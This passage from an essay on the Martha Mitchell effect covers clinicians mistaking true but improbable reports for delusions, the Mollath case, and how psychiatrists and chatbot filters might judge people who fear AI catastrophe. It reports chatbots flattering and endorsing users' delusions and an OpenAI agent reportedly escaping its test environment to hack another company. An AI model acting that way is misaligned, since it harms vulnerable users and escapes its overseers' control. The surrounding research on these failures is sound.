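On 22 June 1972, Martha Mitchell telephoned Helen Thomas, a reporter at United Press International. The call broke off after Thomas heard her say "You just get away." When Thomas rang John Mitchell, he said his wife got "a little upset about politics". A few days later another reporter found her with badly bruised arms. She said that her security guard, Steve King, had pulled the telephone cord from the wall, that men had held her captive, and that a doctor had injected her with a tranquilliser. Nixon's aides told the press that she had a drinking problem, which was true, and suggested that she was in a psychiatric hospital.

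She had also accused the campaign of "dirty tricks", and the courts supported her claim. On 1 January 1975 a jury convicted her husband of perjury, obstruction of justice and conspiracy. The following month McCord said that she had been "basically kidnapped". King denies it, and prosecutors never charged him.

The usual accounts of Martha Mitchell's life name no psychiatrist who diagnosed a delusion, although the popular version of her story treats it as a case of psychiatric misdiagnosis. The people who called her unstable were her husband's political allies. McCord's account was presumably secondhand, because police had arrested him in Washington for the burglary days before the events in California. Mitchell also didn't expose the burglary, and at first she defended her husband as a scapegoat. Nixon later said that without her there would have been no Watergate, by which he meant that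 she had distracted her husband from running the campaign properly.

### How the mistake happens

Brendan Maher, a psychologist who thought that delusions begin with strange experiences, named the Martha Mitchell effect in 1988. In his account, clinicians mistake a true but improbable report for a symptom because they do not or cannot check whether the events happened. Vaughan Bell and colleagues later gave typical examples: patients say that criminals are after them, that the police are watching them, or that a spouse is unfaithful.

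*When Delusion Becomes Reality* describes an Iranian case in which one mistake led to another. Ms A, a 42-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, had been certain for four years that her husband was unfaithful. Her evidence was some unexplained spending and some changes in his routine, so her report sounded improbable. The psychiatrists checked it only by asking her husband, who had the most reason to lie, and he denied everything.

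Several psychiatrists saw her over six years, and they took her insistence, distress and poor sleep as signs of illness. They tried three antipsychotic drugs, for six, eight and nine months, and none weakened her belief. They concluded that she had a treatment-resistant delusion, although the drugs would presumably also have failed if her belief were true.

By this stage her long record of delusional disorder made each new psychiatrist less likely to question the diagnosis. Her psychiatrists moved on to electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. After the first session her husband asked to see the psychiatrist alone. He admitted to a relationship of more than five years and a secret second marriage, and demanded that the psychiatrist stop the treatment and not tell her why.

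Ms A had held her belief for four years when she first saw a psychiatrist and for about ten when her husband confessed, but he admitted to an affair of only a little over five years. Unless he understated its length or had an earlier one, she had been certain of his infidelity for several years before it began. The case report says that she read too much into minor clues. She may have been both deluded and correct, like the jealous husband whom Jaspers described, but her psychiatrists could not tell, because they had never established whether her husband was unfaithful.

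### Gustl Mollath and the bank

A German case is much better documented. Gustl Mollath restored vintage cars in Nuremberg, and his wife Petra was a financial adviser at HypoVereinsbank. She moved out in May 2002. Mollath accused her and her colleagues of moving clients' untaxed money to Switzerland, and wrote to the bank, which began an internal audit. In December 2003 he sent prosecutors a complaint with a list of 91 "witnesses and perpetrators", and referred them to a 106-page folder he had given to a court. He described the affair as the largest scandal of its kind, with billions at stake.

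Meanwhile his wife had accused him of violence. *2 BvR 371/12* (2013), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), summarises a regional court's findings of 8 August 2006. The regional court found that in 2001 he had punched his wife at least 20 times, bitten her and choked her until she lost consciousness, and that in 2002 he had held her in their flat for an hour and a half. It also found that he had later damaged the cars of people connected with her or with the cases against him, sometimes puncturing tyres so that they went flat only after the driver had set off. The regional court acquitted him because he might not have been criminally responsible, but it considered him dangerous and committed him to a psychiatric hospital.

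The court held that Mollath was delusional in connecting almost everyone he dealt with to illegal transfers, whether or not any had taken place. Three court-appointed psychiatrists concluded in 2005, 2008 and 2011 that he had a delusional disorder. Another psychiatrist questioned the diagnosis in 2007, and a fifth, whose report Mollath's lawyer submitted, rejected it in 2011.

In 2013 a committee of the Bavarian parliament investigated how the authorities had handled the case. Its report, the Bayerischer Landtag's *Schlussbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses zur Untersuchung eines möglichen Fehlverhaltens bayerischer Justiz- und Finanzbehörden* (2013), notes that many of the psychiatrists left open whether the core allegations were true, which they could do because a delusion can grow around a true belief. But it is hard to judge how far someone's suspicions go beyond the evidence without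 knowing the evidence. If bank staff really were breaking the rules and officials were ignoring him, it would be easier to understand why he suspected the officials too.

The question of Mollath's sanity also affected how officials treated his complaint. In February 2004 Otto Brixner, the judge who would preside over his trial two years later, told the tax office by phone that Mollath was due for a psychiatric assessment. The Bayerischer Landtag report says that the call confirmed the investigator's view of Mollath as a crackpot and habitual complainer, but did not decide the matter, since the investigator had already begun a note dismissing most of the claims. The committee's majority argued in 2013 that investigators would have to weigh anything Mollath told them with his illness in mind.

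### What the audit and the retrial established

The bank had finished its audit in March 2003, nearly three years before Mollath lost his freedom, but kept it confidential. Prosecutors asked for it only in December 2011, after the bank told a television programme that his former wife had broken its instructions on Swiss business. The auditors had found that all the employees concerned had seriously breached internal rules and outside regulations, including tax and money-laundering law. They suspected staff of steering clients to another Swiss bank in return for commissions. Most of these findings came from the auditors' own research, since Mollath had refused to help them.

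The auditors ended their report by stating that all the allegations they could check had turned out to be true, and the press quoted this sentence widely. The auditor later told the committee that the statement was probably wrong. The committee's majority agreed, because the audit itself had found some of the allegations false. Opposition members filed a dissenting report.

Mollath left hospital on 6 August 2013, nearly seven and a half years after he was first detained. A higher court had ordered a retrial because the medical certificate describing his wife's injuries carried the name of a doctor who had never examined her, and the doctor's son had written it. Mollath's allegations about the bank were not the reason for his release. Later that month, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the 2011 orders to keep him in hospital had violated his right to liberty. The psychiatrist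 had first written that further offences seemed possible and then told the court that they were very likely, and the judges had not addressed the discrepancy.

At the retrial in Regensburg in 2014, the court called another psychiatrist, Norbert Nedopil, to give an expert opinion (transcript in *Strafverfahren gegen Gustl Mollath*, 2014). The court found that the conditions for confining Mollath had not been met. It considered the 2001 assault proven but not the other charges. It still acquitted him again, because a retrial could not leave him worse off than the first verdict had. Mollath appealed against the court's reasons and lost. The reasons for an acquittal can violate a defendant's rights, but only if they burden him intolerably (Safferling, 2016). In 2019 Bavaria paid him €600,000.

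| Mollath's position | What later emerged |
|---|---|
| Bank staff broke the rules in their Swiss business | The audit confirmed it, and the bank said that his former wife was among them |
| His wife and her colleagues moved untaxed money | The audit found no proof |
| The scandal ran to billions | The documents pointed to 44 transfers in one year, worth 18.5 million marks (about €9.5 million) |
| The bank, doctors and officials conspired to silence him | The committee's majority found no conspiracy |
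| He did not assault his wife | The retrial court found that he did |

In 2012 tax investigators opened cases against a few of the 91 people on his list. This supports him less than it seems to, because the former head of the tax investigation office thought that five in any 50 people might well be evading tax. At that rate, a list of 91 random names would include about nine evaders.

It is also easy to see why nobody looked harder in 2004. The investigator handled 500 to 600 cases a year, and 95% of the tips he received needed no further inquiry. Franz Schindler, an opposition politician, admitted that anyone who read Mollath's papers without knowing the background would have thought him a crackpot. But if the 95% applies to all those cases, an investigator who dismissed every tip would nearly always be right but would still miss 25 to 30 cases a year that deserved a closer look.

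### Sluggish schizophrenia

Mollath's psychiatrists thought they didn't need to check his claims, whereas the Soviet authorities often didn't want to check what dissidents said. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) reports that "sluggish schizophrenia" was the main diagnosis used against dissidents, and that the psychiatrists behind this practice caused thousands of people to be forced into hospital.

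The concept of sluggish schizophrenia came from the Moscow school of Andrei Snezhnevsky. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* explains that Western psychiatrists were then restricting schizophrenia to its most severe forms, while Snezhnevsky extended it to people who were not psychotic. The sluggish form progressed slowly and appeared mainly as indirect signs and small changes in personality. The diagnosis didn't require hallucinations or disorganised speech, so a second psychiatrist could not refute it by finding neither.

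Soviet psychiatrists also wrote of "delusions of reformism", treating the conviction that the state needed to change as a symptom. In 1969 psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had become a human rights campaigner, and found him sane. The Serbsky Institute in Moscow then diagnosed a paranoid condition with reformist ideas, and he spent years in psychiatric hospitals. After he left for the United States, American psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness.

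These diagnoses were useful to the state because, as *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* points out, a hospital stay has no fixed end, unlike a prison sentence, and spares the authorities from having to answer the person they have locked up. But *By any Other Name …* argues that Snezhnevsky probably didn't design his theory for this purpose, and that in a country with independent courts and universities the theory would have been one more way of classifying mental illness. Soviet psychiatrists who refused to cooperate with the police or the KGB (the security service) risked dismissal and prosecution.

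The World Psychiatric Association condemned the political abuse of psychiatry in the Soviet Union in 1977, and the Soviet psychiatric society resigned in 1983 when it faced expulsion. In 1989 an American delegation interviewed current and former patients in the Soviet Union and concluded that hospitals had held people who had no mental disorder. The association readmitted the Soviet society later that year, after Soviet representatives acknowledged that psychiatrists had been used for political ends.

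### How common is it?

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians diagnose a true report as a delusion. Researchers would have to take a random sample of patients with the diagnosis and investigate each belief independently, which would be expensive and often intrusive. The known cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because people hear about them only when, for example, a husband confesses or an audit leaks. These cases show that the error happens, but it could be rare, or fairly common and seldom discovered.

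The rate must also vary with the belief. Affairs are common, so a psychiatrist who diagnoses delusional jealousy without checking runs a considerable risk of being wrong. The risk is much smaller with a patient who says the Dutch government controls his thoughts through transmitters.

### Check first, where checking is possible

Clinicians should check what they can before diagnosing a delusion. Mollath's side went further, arguing to the Constitutional Court that nobody could assume a delusion until someone had tested whether his statements were true. That is a little too strict, because a clinician can't investigate every claim of a patient who makes hundreds, and some patients are plainly ill whatever the facts turn out to be. A reasonable rule would require more checking as the consequences become more serious. A psychiatrist might begin a conversation about jealousy without checking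 anything, but should find out much more before giving someone electroconvulsive therapy or recommending years of confinement.

The check should also come from someone without a stake in the answer. Ms A's husband had a stake, as did Mollath's wife and her employer. Such a check can be hard to arrange. The Bayerischer Landtag report argues that prosecutors had no legal power to demand the audit in 2004 and that the bank would have refused an informal request. An informal request did fail in December 2011, when prosecutors telephoned the bank, and they obtained the audit only after a formal request to its lawyer. Still, a court about to commit a man to hospital indefinitely had a much better reason to ask than a prosecutor with a vague tip.

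The rule has a more basic limit when the belief is a forecast, because no existing record can show whether AI will cause human extinction. But before calling the forecasters deluded, someone can still check their premises about the present.

One such premise is that AI agents sometimes do harm that their makers neither intended nor prevented, as when the OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. An investigator could start checking this case with a phone call, since both companies should have records of what happened. The records might also help the investigator judge whether LeCun is right to blame leaky test environments.

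Another premise is that AI is speeding up its own development, as Hubinger says. An outside team could test this by giving engineers at a lab research tasks, deciding at random which tasks they may use AI for, and comparing how long they take. Repeating the test every few months would also show whether the effect was growing. The lab's own estimate would be less reliable, because a company may want to impress investors or reassure regulators.

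If either premise were false, the arguments that depend on it would be weaker. If both were true, a critic could not dismiss the premises as imaginary, but the step from them to human extinction would still need its own support. Similarly, Mollath was right that money had gone to Switzerland against the bank's rules, but that did not show that there were billions.

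## Applying the clinical tests to people who fear AI catastrophe

Psychiatrists have already had to distinguish a patient's delusion about a hazard from scientists' warnings about it. The closest precedent for AI is a case involving climate change.

### The boy who was afraid to drink

In 2008 Joshua Wolf and Robert Salo, of the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, published a case report, *Water, water, everywhere, nor any drop to drink*, about a 17-year-old with what they called a "climate change delusion". He believed that, because of climate change, the water he drank could exhaust the supply and kill millions of people within days. *Patient suffered from 'climate change delusion'* (Nowak, 2008) reports that he became suicidal, tried to stop drinking and kept checking the taps at home for leaks. *Soaring seas, forest fires and deadly drought* (Jack and Panchal, 2021) adds that he had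 visions of an apocalypse. He was diagnosed with major depression with psychotic features.

Climate change does threaten water supplies, but he had added the delusion that his own drinking would bring on the disaster. A person drinks roughly two litres a day. If that were enough to empty Melbourne's reservoirs, his millions of neighbours would have emptied them long before. His doctors could see that his belief was false without having any opinion about climate science.

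Andrew Bolt, a columnist at Melbourne's *Herald Sun*, drew a much broader conclusion from the case, writing that members of the Australian government seemed to suffer from the same delusion. The American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh read from Bolt's article on his radio show. Improbable Research's *Logic Lesson* (2008) mocked the reasoning as a rule that if one mentally ill person babbles about a subject, "then the whole subject is crazy". A science blogger quoted in The Week's *Is 'climate change delusion' the next epidemic?* objected more soberly that the case was about a sick teenager.

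Delusions are often about whatever people fear at the time. Jack and Panchal report that end-of-the-world delusions used to feature plague, famine and asteroids, and that American patients had delusions about syphilis in the early twentieth century, Nazis during the Second World War and communists during the Cold War. Syphilis, Nazis and communists all existed, and patients' delusions about these threats did not make the threats less dangerous.

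### A patient who had read the science

An Irish case was harder to judge. Mulligan, O'Callaghan and Guerandel (2023), in *Don't Look Up*, describe a 25-year-old man whose family doctor suspected that his beliefs about climate change were delusional. He had been preoccupied with the subject for three years, since taking part in a climate march and then seeing what failing crops had done to local farmers. He expected mass extinctions soon and regular flooding at his parents' house near the coast. He had stopped working, withdrawn from people who did not share his concern, and at times had suicidal thoughts. He also used cannabis often and had taken psychedelics, which he said had helped him keep an open mind about the issue.

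At his first assessment, the mental health team thought he had overvalued ideas and delusional beliefs, and prescribed an antipsychotic and an antidepressant. A specialist early psychosis team then ruled out delusions. His speech was coherent throughout, and he could cite specific research, including the technical summary of a major United Nations climate report, and had understood it accurately. He told one psychiatrist that people in denial about climate change were the delusional ones. Two months of medication brought little relief. Mulligan and colleagues had difficulty fitting him into any diagnosis, though he may have had mild to moderate depression.

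Both patients were distressed about the same hazard and had read about it online. The boy in Melbourne thought he was the danger himself, while the Irish patient thought the hazard threatened everybody. Mulligan and colleagues thought the Irish patient's conclusions required a smaller leap of logic and were less bizarre and less grandiose than the boy's.

Climate scientists largely agree about the main risks, so the Irish team could compare their patient's beliefs with a consensus. A psychiatrist seeing someone afraid that AI will cause extinction can't do this, because AI experts disagree about that risk. The psychiatrist can still check whether the patient describes the debate accurately. For example, a patient who says that Hubinger puts the risk above 10% is reporting Hubinger's estimate correctly, whether or not the estimate is right.

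### Delusions about AI, and delusions that chatbots reinforce

Accounts of "AI psychosis" often group delusions about AI with delusions that a chatbot has reinforced. A woman who thinks an algorithm chooses her adverts to torment her has a delusion about AI, even if she has never used a chatbot. A man who thinks his mother is poisoning him has a delusion about his mother, though a chatbot that agrees with him may strengthen it. Bokhari and colleagues cite patients who felt that their phones or social media apps could read their minds or were choosing posts to harass them.

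The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 20 cases from media reports for a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the recurring themes in that paper's cases as spiritual awakening, the belief that an AI is sentient, and romantic attachment. The list does not include fear that AI will kill everyone, and many of these people seem to have been too fond of AI.

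Some of the conversations were still alarming. In one case that Augustin and colleagues take from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. It replied "Great eye" and produced references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, the chatbot suggested that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Press reports are a poor guide to how common such cases are, because journalists choose striking ones and seldom have access to medical records.

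Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, or about one in 1,400, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by worsening delusions (Aarhus University's *New research*). The true number could be much higher, because staff don't always ask about chatbots or record the answer. It could also be lower, because some of the 38 might have got worse anyway, and the researchers say they have not shown that chatbots were the cause.

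By OpenAI's count, 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. This figure doesn't measure how many users ChatGPT made ill.

The cause of psychosis is hard to establish even in a detailed case. Pierre and colleagues published the first clinical case of psychosis that began during chatbot use. The patient was a young woman who had worked on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so she presumably knew more about them than most users. López González recounts in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the patient, after losing sleep, hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." According to Augustin and colleagues, she later relapsed after stopping her antipsychotics and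 returning to the chatbot, so either change could have caused the relapse.

Chat logs show the order in which ideas appeared. Mehta and colleagues used their 19 users' logs to compare a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other with one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. The model with mutual influence fitted much better. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but timing can't prove causation. A week of bad sleep, for example, might explain both a user's long conversations and their growing delusion.

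Later models seem to reinforce delusions less, though not uniformly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users to a range of models and had another model score the replies. In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. The figure was 16% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20. The study deliberately used harmful stretches, so these figures greatly overestimate the rates in ordinary use. Longer conversations were riskier. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%.

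According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, people with delusions of this kind, like people with delusional disorder, often lack the other symptoms of psychosis, such as disorganised thinking. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who slept badly and had delusions about an AI-enhanced spiritual awakening, but no hallucinations.

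### Ordinary anxiety

Most people who fear AI are not delusional, and some see therapists. In early October, about a month after Coxon resigned, Coleman (2026) gathered comments from several therapists in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that discussing fears about AI was now a regular part of her working day, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. She said clients outside technology were worried too. Mark Wilkes, writing in *Deseret News*, called this fear "techistential dread" and compared it to vertigo.

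This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a few therapists, one of whom practises where AI companies are concentrated. It shows that some people are worried enough to raise the subject in therapy, but not how many. It also covers several worries, since Wilkes included uncertainty about whether a new technology would increase people's opportunities or threaten them.

Strong worry about a global threat can be very common. Mulligan and colleagues cite a survey of 10,000 children and young people in ten countries, nearly 60% of whom said they were very or extremely worried about climate change. Strong worry alone doesn't show that a person is ill, so a clinician needs to know how the worry affects the person and whether the person has added beliefs of their own to it, as the boy in Melbourne had.

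### Four invented people

Suppose a psychiatrist sees four people who all believe that AI could cause human extinction.

- A researcher at an AI lab puts the chance at 10% within ten years. She says she would lower it to 3% if models turned out to behave just as well when they couldn't tell that anyone was testing them. She reached this view over several years of work and arguments with colleagues, and it doesn't keep her awake.
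- An electrician has spent most of every night for three weeks talking to a chatbot. One night he realised that it had chosen him to stop a superintelligence from ending the world in March. His sister showed him that the chatbot would say the same to her, and he replied that it was protecting his identity. He has stopped going to work and sleeps two hours a night without feeling tired. His speech is clear, and he hears no voices.
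- A student read in September that some experts put the risk at about 10%. She accepts the figure because she has no way to improve on it, and would accept a lower one just as readily. Over the term she has slept less and less, her mood has sunk, and she has stopped going to lectures.
- A bookkeeper belongs to an online group whose members are certain that AI will kill everyone. He came to agree with them over two years of reading. The group dismisses every critic as a paid agent of the AI companies, and thinks it would be right to kill AI researchers. He does his job well and has no psychiatric symptoms.

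The psychiatrist scores each person from 0 to 2 on seven of the tests, where 0 means no sign of a problem and 2 means a clear sign. This scale is only for illustration and has no clinical standing.

| Test | Researcher | Electrician | Student | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 0 (says 10%) | 2 (certain) | 0 (says 10%) | 2 (certain) |
| Resistance to evidence | 0 (says what would lower her figure) | 2 (explains away his sister's demonstration) | 0 (would accept a lower figure) | 2 (dismisses all critics as paid) |
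| Self-reference | 0 | 2 (chosen to save the world) | 0 | 0 |
| Belief that nobody else shares | 0 (colleagues agree) | 2 (only the chatbot agrees) | 0 (took it from experts) | 0 (his group agrees) |
| Sudden onset | 0 (several years) | 2 (one night) | 0 (a term) | 0 (two years) |
| Loss of function | 0 | 2 (stopped working) | 2 (stopped studying) | 0 |
| Accompanying signs | 0 | 1 (hardly needs sleep, but no hallucinations) | 1 (low mood and insomnia) | 0 |
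| Total | 0 | 13 | 3 | 4 |

The researcher shows no sign of illness. Whether her worry is warranted depends on her reasons for saying 10% rather than 1%, and the psychiatrist has no special ability to judge those reasons.

The electrician probably has a delusion, perhaps as part of a manic episode, since he hardly sleeps and doesn't feel tired. His case complicates Pierre's method of asking where a belief came from. Like the young man who had read Infowars, he can name his source. But thousands of people had read the same Infowars pages, whereas the chatbot produced its claim for the electrician alone, in reply to his own messages. Its agreement also doesn't support the belief, because his sister has shown that it will agree with anyone. The psychiatrist can still check the chat log to see whether the chatbot or the electrician himself first suggested that he was special.

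The student is unwell, but not deluded. A therapist can treat her insomnia and low mood without trying to change her estimate of the risk. Telling her the risk is zero would express a questionable opinion about AI, and it might drive her away. An earlier team treating the Irish patient noticed that he stopped engaging when he sensed a clinician did not take his fears as seriously as he wanted.

The bookkeeper fits the definition of an extreme overvalued belief. He may be dangerous and the student is not, yet his total is only one point higher than hers, so adding up the scores is a bad way to decide who needs urgent attention. None of the seven tests covers violence, so a psychiatrist would have to ask separately whether he has a target, a weapon or a plan. His belief that killing is justified also goes well beyond his belief about AI, because even if extinction were certain on the present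 course, killing researchers might not prevent it.

### Why the scores don't bear on the claim

All four people believe that AI could cause human extinction, but their totals range from 0 to 13. The scores differ because of what each person has added to that belief, how they came to hold it and how they are living with it.

The scores would also be the same whether or not the claim turned out to be true. If a superintelligence did try to end the world in March, the electrician would have been right, but he would still have reached his belief through sleepless nights and a chatbot that agrees with everyone. Similarly, a husband with delusional jealousy may really have an unfaithful wife. If AI turned out to be harmless, the researcher would have been wrong about the danger but would not have been ill.

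The electrician's illness would count against the claim only if delusions about AI catastrophe were more common when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. But the content of delusions comes from whatever frightens people, and people are frightened of both real and imaginary dangers. If such delusions are equally common either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and meeting the electrician should not change the psychiatrist's estimate of the risk.

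The test for resistance to evidence does require some knowledge of AI. A psychiatrist who wrongly thinks experts agree that AI is safe might give the researcher a 2 for ignoring them. To avoid this mistake, the psychiatrist needs to know what experts disagree about, though not which of them is right.

The tests work the same way on people who aren't worried about AI. A salesman who is certain that AI poses no danger and dismisses every warning as marketing would score 2 for conviction and 2 for resistance to evidence. His total of 4 would equal the bookkeeper's, though few people would suggest that he see a psychiatrist.

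### Attacks in 2026

Fear of AI may already have led to violence. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with throwing an incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, published a week after the attack, reports that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit its glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was concerned about existential threats. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering the head of an insurance company.

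These reports concern an alleged act and a possible motive. Gizmodo's account does not mention any psychiatric assessment, how certain he was, whether he thought anyone had chosen or targeted him, or whether he had symptoms of illness. This is too little information to compare him with anyone in the table. Two teams of psychiatrists examined Breivik and reached opposite conclusions, so a charge and a document are a very weak basis for a diagnosis.

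Gizmodo mentions a second incident two days later, in which two people supposedly fired a gun near Altman's home. The initial suspects had left jail by the time the article appeared, and police were still investigating. The article gives no motive.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, responded to the violence by saying that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo objected that AI executives had issued the same warnings, and quoted Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Warnings may well affect how much violence there is, which is a good reason to word them carefully. But true warnings can inspire violence as easily as false ones, so the violence doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

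### Chatbots that screen for delusion

A chatbot could check its users' messages for signs of delusion and respond differently when it finds them. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and colleagues suggested such filters after studying the chat logs, but recognised that privacy could be an obstacle. The filters would sometimes flag people who are merely worried, or who are reporting something strange but true.

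Researchers have compared automated labels with human ones. Mehta and colleagues' labelling system had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 on users' messages. Most human raters would not have applied the delusional label to a third of the messages the system gave it to, and the system missed a fifth of the messages that most raters would have labelled delusional. The automated judge in *DelusionEval*, which scored chatbots' behaviour, matched the human majority 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

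*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports better results (precision 0.94, recall 0.88), but on an easier task. Its classifier learned to distinguish 1,500 posts in Reddit forums chosen for delusion-related language from 1,500 posts in other forums. When two people read 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum-based ones only 80% of the time. The classifier may therefore have learned partly how people in certain forums write, and someone with an unusual but accurate story could write the same way.

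Nobody appears to have published an error rate for statements that are true but unusual. The existing figures can't provide one, because they measure agreement with human judgement. Mehta and colleagues' raters judged how plausible a message was, not whether it was true. If Martha Mitchell had typed that men were holding her captive in California, the raters might have called it a delusion, and a system that agreed with them would have counted as accurate.

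Other studies test for different failures. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same scripted conversation, in which a simulated user drifts over 30 messages from mildly odd experiences into psychosis. Such a script can show whether a model misses a developing psychosis, but not whether it raises false alarms about healthy people.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models, matching each delusional user with a comparison user who was equally distressed but had no delusion. The weakest models accepted delusional ideas in more than half of their replies to delusional users, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. Models were less likely to confirm delusions when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and drew up guidance on how to respond. That assessment didn't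 help without the guidance, and it was unreliable in the models that most needed it. Assessing the user's distress before replying didn't make models less likely to confirm delusions. The comparison users described ordinary distress, so the study doesn't show how the models would treat someone with a true but improbable story.

Such systems could easily misjudge people who fear AI catastrophe. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) gives its language models a list of delusion types, and the definition of one "includes a conviction that a major catastrophe will occur". Read literally, this covers the bookkeeper, and also a volcanologist who is sure that a volcano will erupt again. It would cover the researcher, who expects humanity to survive, only if the system missed the difference between "will" and "could". *Who's in Charge?*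 (2026) rated how chatbots respond to questionable claims. Its examples include a user who suggests that global warming will imminently cause human extinction, and its rubric also includes claims about 5G towers and election fraud. A chatbot shouldn't simply agree with any of these, but a user who is wrong about the climate isn't necessarily ill.

Even a filter with a small error rate would wrongly flag many people. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the filter caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 560 people correctly and about 9,990 wrongly, so about one flag in 19 would be right. That accuracy might be acceptable if the chatbot merely stopped flattering the user and suggested some sleep, which would do a healthy person little harm, but it would be far too low to justify calling the police or telling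 an employer.

*Delusion Is Not a Bug* argues that the main danger is that a chatbot makes an interpretation seem coherent before the user has had time to examine it. It concludes that designers should try to help people stay uncertain for longer, and that detection is the wrong goal. One advantage of this approach is that the chatbot doesn't have to decide who is ill. The electrician might have benefited if the chatbot had asked, on the first night, what else could explain his feeling of having been chosen, and the same question would not harm a user who was right.

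Companies that do want to screen users could measure the missing error rate fairly cheaply. They could collect true reports that sounded improbable at first, such as Mollath's claim about the bank's Swiss business or the news that an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company. They would rewrite each one as a worried user might phrase it, mix in invented reports that sound equally strange, and count how often the filter flagged each kind. Some of the true reports should be more recent than the filter's training data, since a user with real news will often describe something that isn't in that data.

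## Judging a claim by who makes it: signs of a crank and arguments from motive

Physicists had to screen strange claims long before AI companies did, because strangers send them far more new theories than they can check. Some physicists and science writers have therefore compiled lists of signs that an author is a crank. These lists save time, but several of the signs reflect an author's standing more than the quality of the theory. Critics of AI catastrophe claims take a similar shortcut when they attribute the fear to what believers gain from it or to the kind of people believers are.

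### Gardner's hermits

The best-known list is by the American science writer Martin Gardner, who described the "hermit scientist" in a 1950 magazine article and expanded it into a book two years later (Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) tells the story). Gardner (1957), in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, considered isolation the most important sign. Cranks have no useful contact with other researchers, so they speak to organisations they founded themselves and write for journals they edit. The second sign was a tendency toward paranoia, which he thought cranks showed in five ways:

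- They consider themselves geniuses.
- They regard other researchers as ignorant or dishonest.
- They believe that the establishment persecutes them, and never consider that it may reject their work because of mistakes.
- They attack the greatest scientists and the best-established theories.
- They write in a complex jargon, some of which they have invented.

Gardner did not think these signs showed that a theory was false. He rated theories on one scale, from almost certainly false to almost certainly true, and scientists' competence on another. He thought it was fair to call someone a crank for persisting with views that all the available evidence contradicts, but not for having new ideas or neurotic motives. On this view, we have to judge the theory first, and the signs then describe the kind of person who tends to hold such theories.

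Judging a theory by the person who proposes it is riskier. Gardner gives the example of Robert Mayer, a German physician whom he calls psychotic but credits with discovering the conservation of energy.

Gardner still defended a certain amount of "pig-headed orthodoxy", because an astronomer can't write a detailed refutation for everyone who announces that the moon is made of green cheese. In a paper on fringe theories, Gradowski describes the resulting paradox that scientists must discount such theories to protect established knowledge but also value them because some turn out to be important.

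### Baez's points

In 1998, the mathematical physicist John Baez turned the signs of a crank into a scoring system, *The Crackpot Index*. According to the introduction to a reprint, *A simple method for rating potentially revolutionary contributions to physics*, he learned to spot crackpots while moderating an online physics newsgroup. Every author begins with −5 points. A statement widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, and sticking to it despite careful correction adds 5. An undefined new term adds 10, a hint that the author deserves a Nobel prize adds 20, and a comparison with Galileo adds 40. The heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions.

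Most of the large penalties are for bad manners. A modest paper with ten false statements scores 10 − 5 = 5, while a correct paper whose author mentions Galileo and the Nobel prize scores 40 + 20 − 5 = 55. A paper also gets 30 points if its author mentions that time in an asylum delayed the work, so Mayer would have been penalized for mentioning his.

Baez's index is partly a joke. The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues suggest that physicists joke about cranks to relieve the stress of discarding theories they can't strictly prove wrong.

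### Fieldwork among fringe physicists

In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) studied people on the scientific fringe. Bartlett interviewed 17 active members and attended three of their conferences. Many were far from ignorant, and at least nine of the 23 presenters at one conference had doctorates in physics or a related subject. The average age in a database of dissident scientists was 65, perhaps because retired people no longer have careers to lose.

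The researchers then proposed six features that distinguish the fringe from mainstream science:

- Pathological individualism is valuing lone brilliance so highly that the judgement of other scientists counts for nothing.
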